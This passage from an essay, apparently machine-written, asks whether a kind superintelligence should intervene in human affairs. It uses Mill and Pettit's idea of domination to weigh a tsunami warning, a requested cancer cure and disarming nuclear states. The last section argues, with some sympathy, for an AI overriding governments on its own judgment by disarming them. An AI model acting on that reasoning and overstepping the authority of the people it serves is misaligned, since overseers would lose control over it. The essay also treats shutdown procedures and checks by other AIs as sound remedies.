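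A superintelligence might struggle to understand what people want, or people might struggle to explain it. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants would want by the ants' own concepts, instead of caring for them as humans see fit. He uses the example to raise the worry that human concepts may be too limited to guide a superintelligence. They may well be too limited for planning the next million years, but a woman with a tumour can say clearly enough that she does not want to die of it.

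The AI's values might also change as it thought about them. One participant in the discussion between Soares and Christiano pointed out that people sometimes reason their way to moral views that horrify others but not themselves. An AI could do the same, so its confidence would be weak evidence that people would approve. This is a strong argument against letting it redesign society on its own authority, and it applies equally to an AI that has reasoned its way into ignoring the sick.

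The economist Jakub Growiec is less hopeful than Schwitzgebel about living with a superintelligence. In a January 2026 essay, he argues that people try above all to control what happens to them. They do not want to fall ill, grow old or die, and they want humanity to be subordinate to nobody. He can see only one good future with a superintelligence in charge, in which it works selflessly towards what humanity would want if people knew more, and he knows of no way to bring that about. He suspects that people might find the loss of control unbearable even in that future, but he calls this an intuition he cannot prove.

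Growiec's view gives people a reason not to build a superintelligence. Once one exists, the view gives little support to strict non-interference, because people would have lost control of the wider future and would still have no control over cancer. A published cure would at least give them some control over the disease.

### Living at the AI's mercy

Help can deepen dependence, and a kind AI would not want people to rely on it so much that they would starve or die if it left. The republican tradition in political philosophy offers a way to think about this dependence. Its central idea is domination, which means living at the mercy of someone who can interfere with you whenever they like. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who helped revive the tradition in the 1990s, discusses a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still not free, because he has to hope that the master's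 mood will last.

An AI that supplied a daily pill against ageing would have great power over the people who took the pill. They might stop criticising the AI for fear of losing the pills. Mill's third objection applies here too, since a very efficient supplier would soon have no competitors.

An AI that never interferes would dominate people as completely as one that helps them. It could take the sunlight tomorrow, and people could not stop it. On Pettit's account, domination depends on what the powerful party can do, so an AI cannot end it by choosing to do nothing. Restraint might even make people's position slightly worse, because they cannot influence an AI that never answers requests, while one that helps on request at least responds to what they say.

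To reduce domination, the AI would have to make people less vulnerable to it or give them some control over what it does. It could publish the formula for the pill instead of selling the pills, and teach chemists to make it in ordinary factories. It could submit to a shutdown procedure, or let other AIs check its work. Some of these measures might be too dangerous if people would use them to build something worse. All of them require the AI to do something for people, so strict non-interference would rule them out. The danger that the AI might suddenly withdraw is also a reason to help in ways that leave people able to carry on alone.

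### Three rescues

The table applies each argument for restraint to a tsunami warning, a cancer cure that patients have requested, and the disarming of a nuclear state against its government's wishes.

| Reason to hold back | Tsunami warning | Cancer cure on request | Disarming a nuclear state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help can ruin people | Very weak: a warning gives nobody new powers | Weak: patients regain ordinary health | Moderate: it could expose a country to invasion |
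| People should run their own affairs | Very weak: they decide whether to leave the beach | Weak: patients decide, though researchers lose a problem to solve | Strong: a government loses its chosen defence |
| Suffering builds character | Very weak: many victims are children | Very weak: other hardships remain | Very weak: a nuclear war could kill billions |
| The AI may be wrong about what is good | Very weak: hardly anyone wants to drown | Weak: patients have said what they want, and trials can test the drug | Strong: even experts disagree about the effects on peace |
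| Help deepens dependence | Moderate: governments might neglect their own sensors | Weak if the AI publishes the formula, stronger if it supplies the drug | Strong: countries would rely on the AI for protection |

Mill discusses a case very like the tsunami, in which a man is about to step onto a bridge that others know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If harm is possible but not certain, the passer-by should warn the man and let him decide, unless he is a child or not thinking clearly. In 2004 the waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, so there was time for a warning, which is the mildest intervention Mill allows in either case. Dependence is the only argument in the table with much force here. An AI could address it by sending warnings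 on condition that governments kept their own sensors working, or by occasionally telling them how well those sensors had performed.

Whether a kind AI should provide the cancer cure depends largely on who has asked. One patient's request does not give the AI permission to treat her neighbour, or settle whether it should publish a formula that the neighbour's doctor might also use. But publication takes nothing from the neighbour, because he can refuse the drug. Soares's worry about a long chain of requests might apply if the patient went on to ask for a better memory, then a calmer temperament, then a different personality. A kind AI could agree to the first request and become more careful as later ones moved further from illness.

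Disarming a state is different because the government would object, and under Christiano's rule a helper should stop when the people it is helping object. But the people in the target cities would presumably want the AI to go ahead, so, as with mirror bacteria, asking everyone would not determine whether it should.

Mill argued that someone who sees another person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in before it happens. On this principle, an AI could disable missiles that a government was about to launch at a city. Mill also warned that authorities are more likely to abuse the power to prevent crimes than the power to punish them, since almost any freedom could make some crime easier to commit. A government that has kept warheads for decades without using them is not evidently preparing to fire them, though it does threaten to do so if attacked. Mill's example of poisons suggests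 a milder policy for such a case. He would allow their sale, because they have legitimate uses, but require sellers to record each buyer's name and purpose. Similarly, the AI could leave every country's warheads in place and keep a public count of them.

The idea of domination makes nuclear disarmament by an AI look better than one might expect. People already live at the mercy of nine nuclear-armed governments, most of which they did not elect. A superintelligence would have people at its mercy whether or not it disarmed anyone, so disarming all nine would remove one threat without giving the AI any new power. But the AI would be using its power against governments that could not appeal, and people would have good reason to wonder what it might take away next.
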